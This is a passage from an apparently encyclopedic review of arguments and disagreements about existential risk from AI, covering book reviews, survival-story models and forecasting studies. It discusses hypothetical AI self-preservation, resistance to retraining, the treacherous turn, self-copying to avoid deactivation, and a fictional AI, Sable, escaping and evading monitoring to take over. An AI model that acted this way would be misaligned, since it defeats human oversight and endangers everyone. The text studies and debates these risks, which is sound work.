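A critic could also accept the whole prediction but dispute whether it describes a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues considered even comfortable disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends. Someone who thinks a safe, prosperous life matters more than influence might disagree.

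### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. New technology has often provoked organized resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expected countries to follow different paths, since the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently. This would make a global and permanent loss of influence less likely.

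Resistance of this kind takes time, so the objection is much stronger against gradual versions of the argument than against Bostrom's, in which a machine could take over the world in a week, before a trade union could do much about it.

But Jedlička also argued that expecting superintelligence might lead people to act before it arrives. He called a large enough reaction a "social singularity" and thought it might slow or prevent its development. This part of his objection applies to nearly every version of the argument, including Bostrom's. It also fits Chalmers's version, because Chalmers had already listed a decision not to build such machines as a defeater.

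Jedlička's claim that both papers use feedback only to make the danger worse isn't quite fair. Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They discussed strikes, regulation, protests and revolution, and argued that most of these would become less effective as AI replaced workers and police. Kasirzadeh allowed for partial recoveries along the way. The disagreement is about how effective resistance would be.

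The historical examples don't settle this, since the Luddites lost, and Jedlička acknowledged that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so if Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers have the most power before AI can replace them, when many may see little reason to use that power.

Jedlička concluded that a smooth decline is less likely than these authors suggest, but accepted that some paths might still end in disempowerment. His objection therefore weakens the claim that people *will* lose their influence more than the claim that they *could*.

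### Power in anyone's hands

Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, who worried that people would lose power, Michael Nielsen worried that some people would gain far too much. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argued that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or machines use that power.

Nielsen gave the example of a doomsday cult that asks a superintelligence to help it start a plague. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. They killed dozens of people but fell far short of their aim. Nielsen feared that superintelligence would supply the competence such groups usually lack.

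Developers can train their systems to refuse such requests, but Nielsen thought this protection was unstable because other people could remove the safeguards or build systems without them. Aligning one superintelligence with its makers' intentions would not stop somebody else from using another.

The argument assumes that the world contains what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to build and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. Nielsen treated a rogue superintelligence as one example. Bostrom's 2019 Vulnerable World Hypothesis is similar but also covers technologies that are expensive and hard to build.

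He thought that many people dismiss existential risk because they doubt that a machine could escape human control. If they are right, that is an objection to Bostrom's argument but not to the scenario of the cult and its plague.

Nielsen also wrote that some people had misunderstood him as saying that rogue AI won't occur, and others as saying that he was worried only about misuse. He said that whether AI gets out of control isn't the fundamental issue. In a postscript two months later, he answered readers who thought he opposed aligning AI at all. He compared alignment to arm strength for a swimmer, which helps up to a point but isn't the same as swimming well. These readers were partly right, since he did argue that most alignment research makes AI more attractive as a product, speeds up its development and may make a catastrophe more likely.

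Showing that no singleton will form doesn't answer Nielsen's concern, because he was worried about a world in which many parties have their own superintelligence. Objections to instrumental convergence don't apply to the cult scenario either, since the cult's members already want to cause a disaster.

Objections to rapid progress are more relevant. Nielsen assumed from the start that superintelligence exists, so a low ceiling on machine intelligence would undermine his argument more than Kulveit and colleagues'. He didn't think it mattered whether superintelligence was decades away, but he expected "a major discontinuity in individual capability" and needed it to answer what he considered the best sceptical response.

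According to that response, institutions will deal with problems as they arise, as they did when countries agreed to protect the ozone layer. Police and intelligence agencies could watch for dangerous groups, and regulators could control laboratory equipment. Nielsen replied that this assumes AI will improve slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Thorstad's reasons for expecting slower progress could therefore strengthen the sceptical response even if superintelligence eventually arrives.

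Critics can also doubt that a recipe for ruin exists. Nielsen mentioned an acquaintance who found the idea extremely unlikely, and admitted that neither of them could prove the other wrong. His best example of a cheap way to cause great damage was fire, which anyone can start. The United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost about $55 billion to fires. The example supports Nielsen's point that small causes can have very large effects, but also shows that a society can contain such a danger if it spends enough.

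Nielsen often used "existential risk" as shorthand that included disasters killing hundreds of millions of people. A critic who argues that no plague could kill everyone answers the literal claim, but not most of what Nielsen feared.

### Two premises and four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offered a much more general argument:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
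2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

They used the two premises to sort the ways humanity might survive into four "survival stories", without claiming that both premises are certain. Most objections in the debate support one of these stories.

| Survival story | Premise it makes false | Objections that support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard | First | Thorstad on diminishing returns; Cegłowski on how little power intelligence brings |
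| **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research | First | Pinker's "don't build one"; Jedlička on organized resistance |
| **Alignment:** the systems' goals keep them from destroying us | Second | Müller and Cannon on machines that reflect; Thorstad on instrumental convergence |
| **Oversight:** people detect and disable dangerous systems | Second | Garfinkel on noticing faults early; the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument |

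Humanity survives if any one of these four stories comes true. If each has a 50% chance when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. Getting that below 1% would require a chance of about 68% for each story. Adding another survival story would also lower the chance of destruction.

Dung objected that the list was incomplete, so the method gave only an upper bound on the risk. For example, the list omitted the possibility that well-behaved AI systems might restrain dangerous ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accepted this as a fifth survival story and agreed that their estimate was an upper bound, but doubted that they had missed much else.

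They also doubted that social unrest would lead to a lasting ban. They knew of no good example of people permanently banning automation because of labour unrest, though they noted that a New Jersey law inspired by similar worries still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. A ban in one country would also give others a reason to continue.

The two premises are easy to remember, but they obscure important differences. Cappelen and colleagues used "extremely powerful" to mean capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. Thorstad doubts that machines will become vastly more intelligent, while Cegłowski doubts that intelligence would let them overpower anyone. Both doubts count as the same objection to the first premise. In their reply to a commentary by Kate Vredenburgh, Cappelen and colleagues explained that this premise even covers fairly weak AI systems that cause extinction over hundreds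 of years.

Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* used Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that the model needed to be more complicated. Cappelen and colleagues answered that the model can include slow disasters because it covers thousands of years. They conceded that their definition of existential risk left out one of Vredenburgh's concerns, a future in which people survive with very low welfare.

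Their definition also excludes "mere loss of control", in which AI systems govern humanity but leave people considerable personal freedom. They might therefore classify some forms of relative disempowerment as survival, while Kulveit and colleagues might classify the same outcomes as a catastrophe.

Cappelen and colleagues thought their approach puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who have to explain how humanity will survive. Vredenburgh described it as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways out. The approach is a good way to find assumptions that sceptics haven't examined. But starting from the second premise gives nobody a reason to believe it, and a sceptic can fairly ask for a reason before choosing a survival story.

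### A defence of alignment

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, asked for an explanation of how AI would destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues had argued that AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's, partly because developers will build them to benefit some people over others. Svarc pointed out that nation-states also have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict. Anyone who predicted that nation-states would destroy humanity would need to explain how, perhaps by discussing nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Cappelen and colleagues had deliberately left this question open for AI, so they had no comparable explanation.

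Svarc also argued, much as Thorstad did, that instrumental convergence doesn't show how much power a system would seek. Svarc thought Cappelen and colleagues needed to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best plan would be to seek power even if doing so destroyed humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues replied that they sympathized with both points, but that the one about convergence did not address their argument. They had claimed only that the chance of alignment failing was above a certain level, not that failure was certain or even likely.

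This complaint is partly justified. Svarc wrote that they hadn't shown why conflict would "necessarily" lead to destruction, but they had never claimed it would. Svarc also asked, more fairly, whether their arguments should make a reasonable person much less confident in alignment. They replied modestly that convergence needed to take only "a few percentage points" off the probability of success. A three-point drop would leave someone who was 95% confident at 92%, though it would raise their estimate of the chance of failure from 5% to 8%.

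They answered the comparison with nation-states by pointing out that states deter one another because they have comparable power, while people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. That is a good reply for superintelligence, but their first premise also covers large numbers of AI systems with roughly human abilities, which people might be able to deter.

### Different premises, same conclusion

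A critic who has answered Bostrom's argument and then reads the argument for gradual disempowerment might complain that proponents keep offering new premises for the same conclusion. If every refutation leads to a new argument for AI risk, it is hard to see what could count against the position.

The complaint is strongest against an individual who gives up a premise without becoming less confident. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% only because they expect a singleton. They then accept that no singleton will form, read about gradual disempowerment, and again put the risk at 20%. It would be a coincidence if the new danger were exactly as likely as the old one had seemed. Garfinkel, by contrast, lowered his estimate when he found flaws in the classic arguments.

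The complaint is much weaker against different people who never shared the same premises. The gradual versions also weren't invented to rescue Bostrom's book. Kulveit and colleagues traced the idea to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed the slow erosion of humanity's potential or core values as an existential risk. Critch and Russell (2023) had also described competition pushing institutions to hand over control gradually in *TASRA*, and Christiano's scenarios came before *TASRA*.

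Proponents can also reply that separate dangers need separate arguments and remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a separate, unintentional pathway involving many AI systems. It recommends managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's economic needs are met, measures that would do little to stop the superintelligence Bostrom describes.

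Each argument should still be open to refutation. Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If companies kept people in charge long after AI could do better, and still prospered, that would be strong evidence against this argument. Cappelen and colleagues' first premise is harder to test, because it covers thousands of years and any AI system capable of threatening humanity's survival.

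The conclusion also changes more than the complaint suggests. Bostrom warned of rapid extinction, Kasirzadeh of a collapse, Nielsen of weapons that almost anyone could use, and Kulveit and colleagues of a loss of human influence that might be comfortable. When proponents change their premises, critics can fairly ask them which of these outcomes they now expect.

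## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

While other authors described slower or less deadly catastrophes, MIRI still held that superintelligence would kill everyone. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defended that view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for a general audience. Several of its sharpest reviewers were worried about AI themselves, and they were soon arguing publicly with MIRI's staff about what the book's premises were. People on both sides withdrew some of what they had written.

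### The book's argument

The title is a conditional claim. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. Max Harms of MIRI endorsed a summary of the book by the reviewer Peter Wildeford in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), whose title abbreviates the book's. Together with passages quoted by Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, that summary gives roughly this argument:

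1. Developers grow AI systems through training that they don't fully understand, so they can't reliably give an ASI the goals they want.
2. An ASI will instead have goals of its own, which won't include keeping people alive.
3. For nearly any such goals, it will want resources and control, and people will be in its way.
4. It will be able to defeat humanity.
5. Developers will have only one chance to get this right, because the first failure will kill everyone.
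6. **Conclusion:** if anyone builds ASI with methods like today's, everyone will die.

The second premise draws on orthogonality, and the third is a strong form of instrumental convergence. None of the premises requires an intelligence explosion. Kraus reports that automated AI research is only one of several reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for expecting ASI. The premises don't require a singleton either. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that they could have told a story about "thousands of superhuman machine intelligences" waiting for the right moment to act together.

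MIRI had made a similar case earlier in 2025 in *The Problem*, which Rob Bensinger mainly wrote and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed. It argues that AI has no ceiling at the human level, that ASI will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, that this would be lethal, and that governments can still prevent it. It too treats an intelligence explosion as possible but not required. MIRI expects ASI to quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage over humans, though not necessarily over rival AI systems. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon, so they conclude that ASI will cause extinction unless it is stopped.

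Critics and allies restated the book's argument in different ways. Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) discusses a version by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in which superintelligence will inevitably come, will inevitably seek to eliminate all humans, and can't be stopped once it exists. Marcus objected that existing AI systems show no malice. Mowshowitz, who recommends the book, fairly replied that Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference. But he also changed "inevitably come" to "a real possibility that could happen soon", which is easier to defend than their claim that ASI "will predictably be developed at some point".

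### Collier on the sudden jump

Clara Collier attributed another premise to the book, an intelligence explosion. Harms quotes the original wording of her *Asterisk* review, *More Was Possible* (2025), in which she called this premise "load-bearing for everything that follows" and complained that Yudkowsky and Soares gave it two sentences. Her main reason, which remains in the revised review, concerned the claim that developers have only one chance. She argued that if AI improves gradually, developers can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, so Yudkowsky and Soares must be assuming that today's systems are too unlike an ASI to teach us anything.

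Harms replied that Yudkowsky considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but that his argument doesn't depend on one. The book includes a story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world, and Harms said Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately made Sable unable to improve itself much until it had won. He also said they consider current research insufficient, not irrelevant. In his analogy, if astronomers discovered an asteroid heading for Earth, existing knowledge of spacecraft would be very relevant, but people might still get only one attempt to deflect it.

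Collier answered in the comments that she had used "the most extreme formulation" and now agreed that it was inaccurate. The published review now refers to "fast takeoff" instead, and notes that Yudkowsky says his argument doesn't need that either. But she held that the argument still requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous system and those before it. She cited the book's story, in which engineers leave Sable to think for 16 hours overnight and it works out how to escape.

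One reader objected that Collier had misdescribed this. In the story, AI models had been thinking since 2024 about how to avoid retraining, and human engineers had designed Sable to reason in something other than English. Collier accepted that she should have been more specific about the engineers' part, but pointed out that Sable later develops a new way of thinking that its creators can't read. Another reader agreed that a more continuous story might not have had a jump in ability that also broke the monitoring. As Harms said, the story contains no intelligence explosion before the takeover, but it does contain a fairly sudden change.

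Suppose developers build ten systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and only the tenth could take over the world. They can recover if any of the first nine fails but not if the tenth does, so they have only one chance with the tenth, however gradual the progress was. If the methods that worked on the ninth system have a 95% chance of working on the tenth, the risk is 5%. If the tenth is so different that they have only a 10% chance, the risk is 90%. Harms was therefore right that having one chance doesn't require a jump in capability, and Collier was right that a near-certain conclusion requires something to make the last step much harder than the others.

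That something could be the treacherous turn rather than a jump in intelligence. MIRI illustrates the treacherous turn in *The Problem* by noting that you learn little from a board game about whether a player would abuse real power. A small increase in ability could then produce a large change in behaviour, which gives Yudkowsky and Soares a reply to Collier. But this reply doesn't show that every method of checking an AI system's goals would fail at that point.

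Collier also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over. She expected a wide range of systems that surpass human experts but can't defeat humanity, and thought the outcome with those systems would depend on how people responded. Biologists had told her that an AI couldn't do the bioengineering in takeover stories without many slow experiments. Harms said this was probably their deepest disagreement but didn't pursue it.

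MIRI had partly anticipated the point in *The Problem*, which grants that a civilization thinking 10,000 times faster than ours couldn't develop technology 10,000 times faster. It argues that such a civilization would plan each test as carefully as space probe designers do, and would favour tiny machines or microbes that can run experiments quickly. That is a reason to expect fast progress, but it doesn't establish whether people would have weeks or years to react.

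Harms conceded that the book doesn't show that everyone would certainly die, and said he hoped it would persuade people that ASI is extremely dangerous. Collier had already said she would accept a book claiming "an unacceptably high chance" of death.

### MacAskill and a 10% chance of ruin

Will MacAskill objected to the same gap without claiming that the book needs an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM" in slang. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes his review at length. He thought AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years, but he saw no good argument for a sudden leap. He complained that the book skips the period between current models and strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align the next.

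He also quoted Paul Christiano, who agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try but thought they could still learn something from earlier failures. In the example of the ten systems, Christiano accepts that the tenth allows no second attempt but thinks the first nine can be useful practice.

In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger answered, as Harms had, that Yudkowsky and Soares consider present work insufficient, not irrelevant. He also thought MacAskill was more or less telling governments to sit back, opposed monitoring computing power, and doubted that AI would greatly speed up AI research. MacAskill denied all three, though he admitted that he had worded a sentence about monitoring badly. His best guess was that full automation would produce three to five years' worth of progress in one year, and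 he gave a 10% to 20% chance to much larger accelerations.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had at first thought this "a ridiculous straw man", and asked about a line in the review that called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important". Bensinger said he had thought the phrase might be a polite way to describe a 1 in 10,000 risk, because he remembered MacAskill as unworried about near-term disasters. His knowledge of MacAskill's views was out of date, though it is reasonable to interpret an ambiguous phrase using what one knows about its author. Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident and should have asked MacAskill which of several views he held. He still thought MacAskill had played down his own worries.

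Both critics used AI models as neutral readers. Shlegeris had some compare Bensinger's summary with the review, and they rated the summary inaccurate and unfair. MacAskill had GPT-5 Pro summarize the book to keep his own biases out, and the output included the claim that building superhuman AI would be "predictably fatal for humanity". Checking one's reading of a text this way takes little effort and is worth doing before publishing a rebuttal. It gives weaker evidence about a premise that an author never states, because the model's output is then also a guess.

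The sharpest disagreement was about probability. Bensinger argued that nobody should be more than 90% confident that all the claims needed for optimism are true, so a race to build superintelligence has at least a 10% chance of ending in ruin. MacAskill replied that the book hadn't argued for a "10% chance of ruin" and that he hadn't argued against one. He was right about the book, whose title says that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. MacAskill put the risk of AI takeover between 1% and 10%, and thought that many partial measures, including ways to slow AI down, would each help.

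Bensinger could still be right about what people should do, because a 10% chance of killing everyone is a strong reason not to race. But that is a different argument with a weaker conclusion, and it doesn't establish that only a worldwide halt would help. MacAskill noted that someone could consistently believe that the risk is 10% and that only a halt would reduce it, but he knew of nobody who believed both.

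MacAskill then restated his objection as a question: if the problem is that current work is insufficient, how can anyone be so confident that it will remain so, even with help from nearly human-level AI and extra time gained through careful controls? He said he was unlikely to respond further, and Bensinger's later exchange with Shlegeris was mostly about other things. One reader asked instead why anyone should be confident that the work *will* be sufficient. Doubt about whether alignment will work is enough to call ASI dangerous, but the claim that everyone will die requires confidence that it will fail.

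### Five ways to survive

Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of the philosophy blogger whose five-stage estimate Harms criticized as a case of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger accepted that the book's argument doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, and Harms praised him for it. His objection was that too many things have to go wrong. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms's response, includes a paraphrase of his five ways to survive that the blogger approved. Each probability assumes that the earlier ways have failed:

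- People never build AI that could decide to seize power (10%).
- Ordinary training makes such AI safe (70%).
- Researchers find better methods, and developers use them (70%).
- A dangerous incident leads people to shut the systems down and ban them (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The remaining risk is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Harms mainly objected that the blogger counted the same evidence more than once. By the third step, ordinary training has already failed, yet the blogger's reasons for optimism there included developers' ability to shape an AI's goals through training. If that failure lowered the third figure from 70% to 30%, the total risk would rise to 6%.

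However, Harms had misread the second step. The blogger wrote "RLHF", or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Harms criticized that specific technique at length, but a commenter pointed out that the blogger meant current alignment methods in general. Harms confirmed this with the blogger and corrected the post. Some of his criticisms still apply, such as the point that training can teach a system to please its judges, but several concerned a method that the estimate doesn't depend on.

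Harms made a better point about the ban. The book predicts what will happen *if* someone builds ASI, so a chance that people will stop in time doesn't count against it. Without the first and fourth steps, the blogger's own figures give 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 7%. That is just above the 5% below which Harms considered an estimate of the risk, given that someone builds ASI, to be overconfident or uninformed. The gap between 7% and the book's near certainty is a real disagreement, mostly about whether people can align such systems.

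Harms also named routes to disaster that the five steps leave out, such as someone using an obedient ASI to make a biological weapon. Such a disaster would make the book's title true, but for the reason Nielsen gives rather than because of the book's premises about alien goals. Harms admitted in a footnote that this came close to defending a bold claim by retreating to an easier one.

The two also disagreed about confidence. Harms said the blogger had caricatured the authors as "99.9% sure". Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, so the caricature overstated the odds about fivefold but not the general attitude. Harms added that the book's thesis is that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He thought no non-expert should become that certain from one short book.

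This distinction is fair, but it gives up much of what the title seems to imply. One commenter, who had reviewed the book, said that readers could reasonably expect it to explain why its authors were nearly certain. Another offered the headings of *The Problem* as a summary of their reasons. The first commenter replied that someone could accept every heading and still think the title had well over a 1% chance of being false. The headings do have the same weakness as Bensinger's "strong defaults". Two are stated only as "very likely", and if each independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is 81%.

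### What the exchanges settled

The table separates the corrections from the disagreements that remained.

| Critic | Misreading corrected | Disagreement uncovered | Dispute about strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collier** | The book does not need an intelligence explosion | Whether experience with weaker AI will help with the first dangerous system | Harms conceded that the book does not establish certainty |
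| **MacAskill** | He does worry about AI takeover and wants governments to be able to act | Whether gradual work, with AI's help, could be enough | Bensinger defended a 10% risk, which is not the book's claim |
| **Bentham's Bulldog** | By "RLHF" he meant current alignment methods in general | Whether those methods or better ones will work | Whether the book has to justify its authors' confidence |

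MIRI made two of the three misreadings that were corrected. The corrections did little to bring the two sides closer to agreement, because each critic still had an objection that didn't depend on a mistake about the book.

Kraus's December 2025 review in *Lawfare* supports this. He quoted the book's thesis accurately, didn't claim that the thesis depends on an intelligence explosion, and still found three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. On whether a misaligned AI would win, he treated the obstacles that Sable overcomes as a list of defences that people could strengthen. On the period before the first superhuman system, he found it implausible that a company would run no real safety tests on such a system, or that nobody would suspect AI of starting a plague.

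Kraus also asked why the authors expect "such a clean break" between systems weak enough to study safely and the first one powerful enough to be a point of no return. The book's online supplement compares relying on earlier alignment methods to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus suggested, only as a guess about their view, that they might expect intelligence to rise sharply past some threshold, as it did between chimpanzees and humans. He may have read the earlier exchanges, so his review isn't fully independent evidence. But he reached much the same objection as Collier and MacAskill without first misstating the argument, and he still thought that even a "small" chance of extinction was arguably too high.

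## 2023 to 2026: studies of where the two sides part

Kraus described Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis accurately and still wasn't convinced. One reviewer can't show how common that is, but researchers have studied larger groups. They had people from both sides talk with each other over eight weeks, surveyed AI experts about what they knew and believed, and used language models to compare the reasoning of podcast guests.

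### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events, estimated the main risks to humanity. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had too many other questions to answer to absorb them.

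The institute designed a follow-up partly to test this, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and nine of them were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Participants argued on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant 31.

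Their estimates barely changed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. The five-point drop had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

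Rosenberg and colleagues also asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and compared each group's own arguments with its opponents' summaries. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The concerned group listed all three when summarising the sceptics' case. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported their opponents' worries about rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence and careless developers.

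Each side described the other's arguments well but not completely. The researchers' condensed version of the concerned group's summaries leaves out the sceptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for such dangerous AI, although two concerned participants did mention how slowly new technology spreads. The sceptics attributed to the concerned group an argument it seldom made, that people should prepare for the worst even if it is unlikely. That argument applies even when the probability is very small, but most of the concerned group thought the probability was large.

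This was not an ideological Turing test, because nobody tried to pass as a member of the other group and the researchers judged the summaries themselves. They also didn't ask participants whether their opponents had understood them, and some participants complained of being misunderstood. But it is hard to believe that these 22 people disagreed mainly because they didn't know each other's arguments.

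### What would have changed their minds

The participants' main task was to find "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. The best crux for bringing the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would find that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world. METR is an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

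Even answering this question would not bring them much closer. A sceptic, alias Blake, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant, alias Yael, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If testers found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Both thought the second result more likely, so the expected gap is a little under 22 points, roughly 5% smaller than the original.

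In their answers to other questions, the two groups treated the same evidence differently. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates.

Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence in AI models would not change the views of the median member of either group. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be too easy to produce. A sceptic thought they would only make people unwilling to let AI act independently. These were ten-minute forecasts, so they may not reveal much, but they suggest that evidence for a premise can fail to change anyone's mind because one side already accepts the premise and the other expects people to respond to the danger in time.

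People on the same side didn't always reason alike. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, five concerned participants would become more worried about a catastrophe and six would become less worried. Some thought such growth would indicate dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it.

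### Which outcome, and by when

The two groups agreed on one premise that critics often attack. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But according to Rosenberg and colleagues, they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in everything that matters, how often it would have goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

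Some of the gap also depends on what "existential catastrophe" means. In this study it meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million or its annual output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. The comfortable disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not count, and neither would Christiano's first scenario if people survived in large numbers. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover. The table shows how the medians change with the outcome and the date.

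| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| Any of several severe outcomes by 2100, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being | 35% | 7.6% |
| Any of the same severe outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

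The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics' in the first row, but only a third higher in the last. The gap in percentage points rises from 20 to 31, then falls to 27 and 10. On either measure, the two groups are closest over the longest period. If they argued about "AI risk" without specifying an outcome and a date, they might seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all, though one sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Even if they specified both, they would still disagree sharply about mass death this century.

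The two groups also trusted different kinds of reasoning. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted that theoretical arguments with many steps are any use for forecasting. The concerned group started from the observation that many species died out after more intelligent humans arrived. The sceptics' doubt about such arguments applies to nearly every version of the case for AI risk, from Bostrom's to Kulveit and colleagues'. It is a reason to be less confident in all of them, but it doesn't identify a false premise in any.

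### Have other sceptics met the argument?

Few AI researchers have spent 80 hours on these questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed them to find out what they know. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

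Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The other cluster is the "uncontrollable agent" view, that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

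The beliefs in each set tend to go together, but they don't divide respondents into two separate camps. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both statements, which are consistent with each other.

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms. For instrumental convergence, 63% had at most heard of the term, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (His abstract says only 21% "had heard of" the term, which his figures contradict.) If the idea is as unfamiliar as the term, many sceptics may be rejecting an argument they have never encountered. Someone who rejects the worry that machines will turn evil, for example, has good reason to do so but has not addressed Bostrom's argument.

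Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity more than from disagreement with the premises. He found that people who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. He also reports that 29% of those familiar with the term thought future AI would be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 23 people were familiar with it, so 29% is about seven people, and at the others' rate it would have been nine or ten.

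Causation might also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The sample included about ten safety researchers who were worried and knew the terms, so they probably account for part of the correlation.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. That statement gives no reason for the drives, so it isn't quite instrumental convergence, but it is close enough that a vocabulary test probably makes AI researchers look less informed than they are.

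Field then randomly assigned each respondent a short text to read: a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. None of them clearly changed people's views. This counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the argument. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

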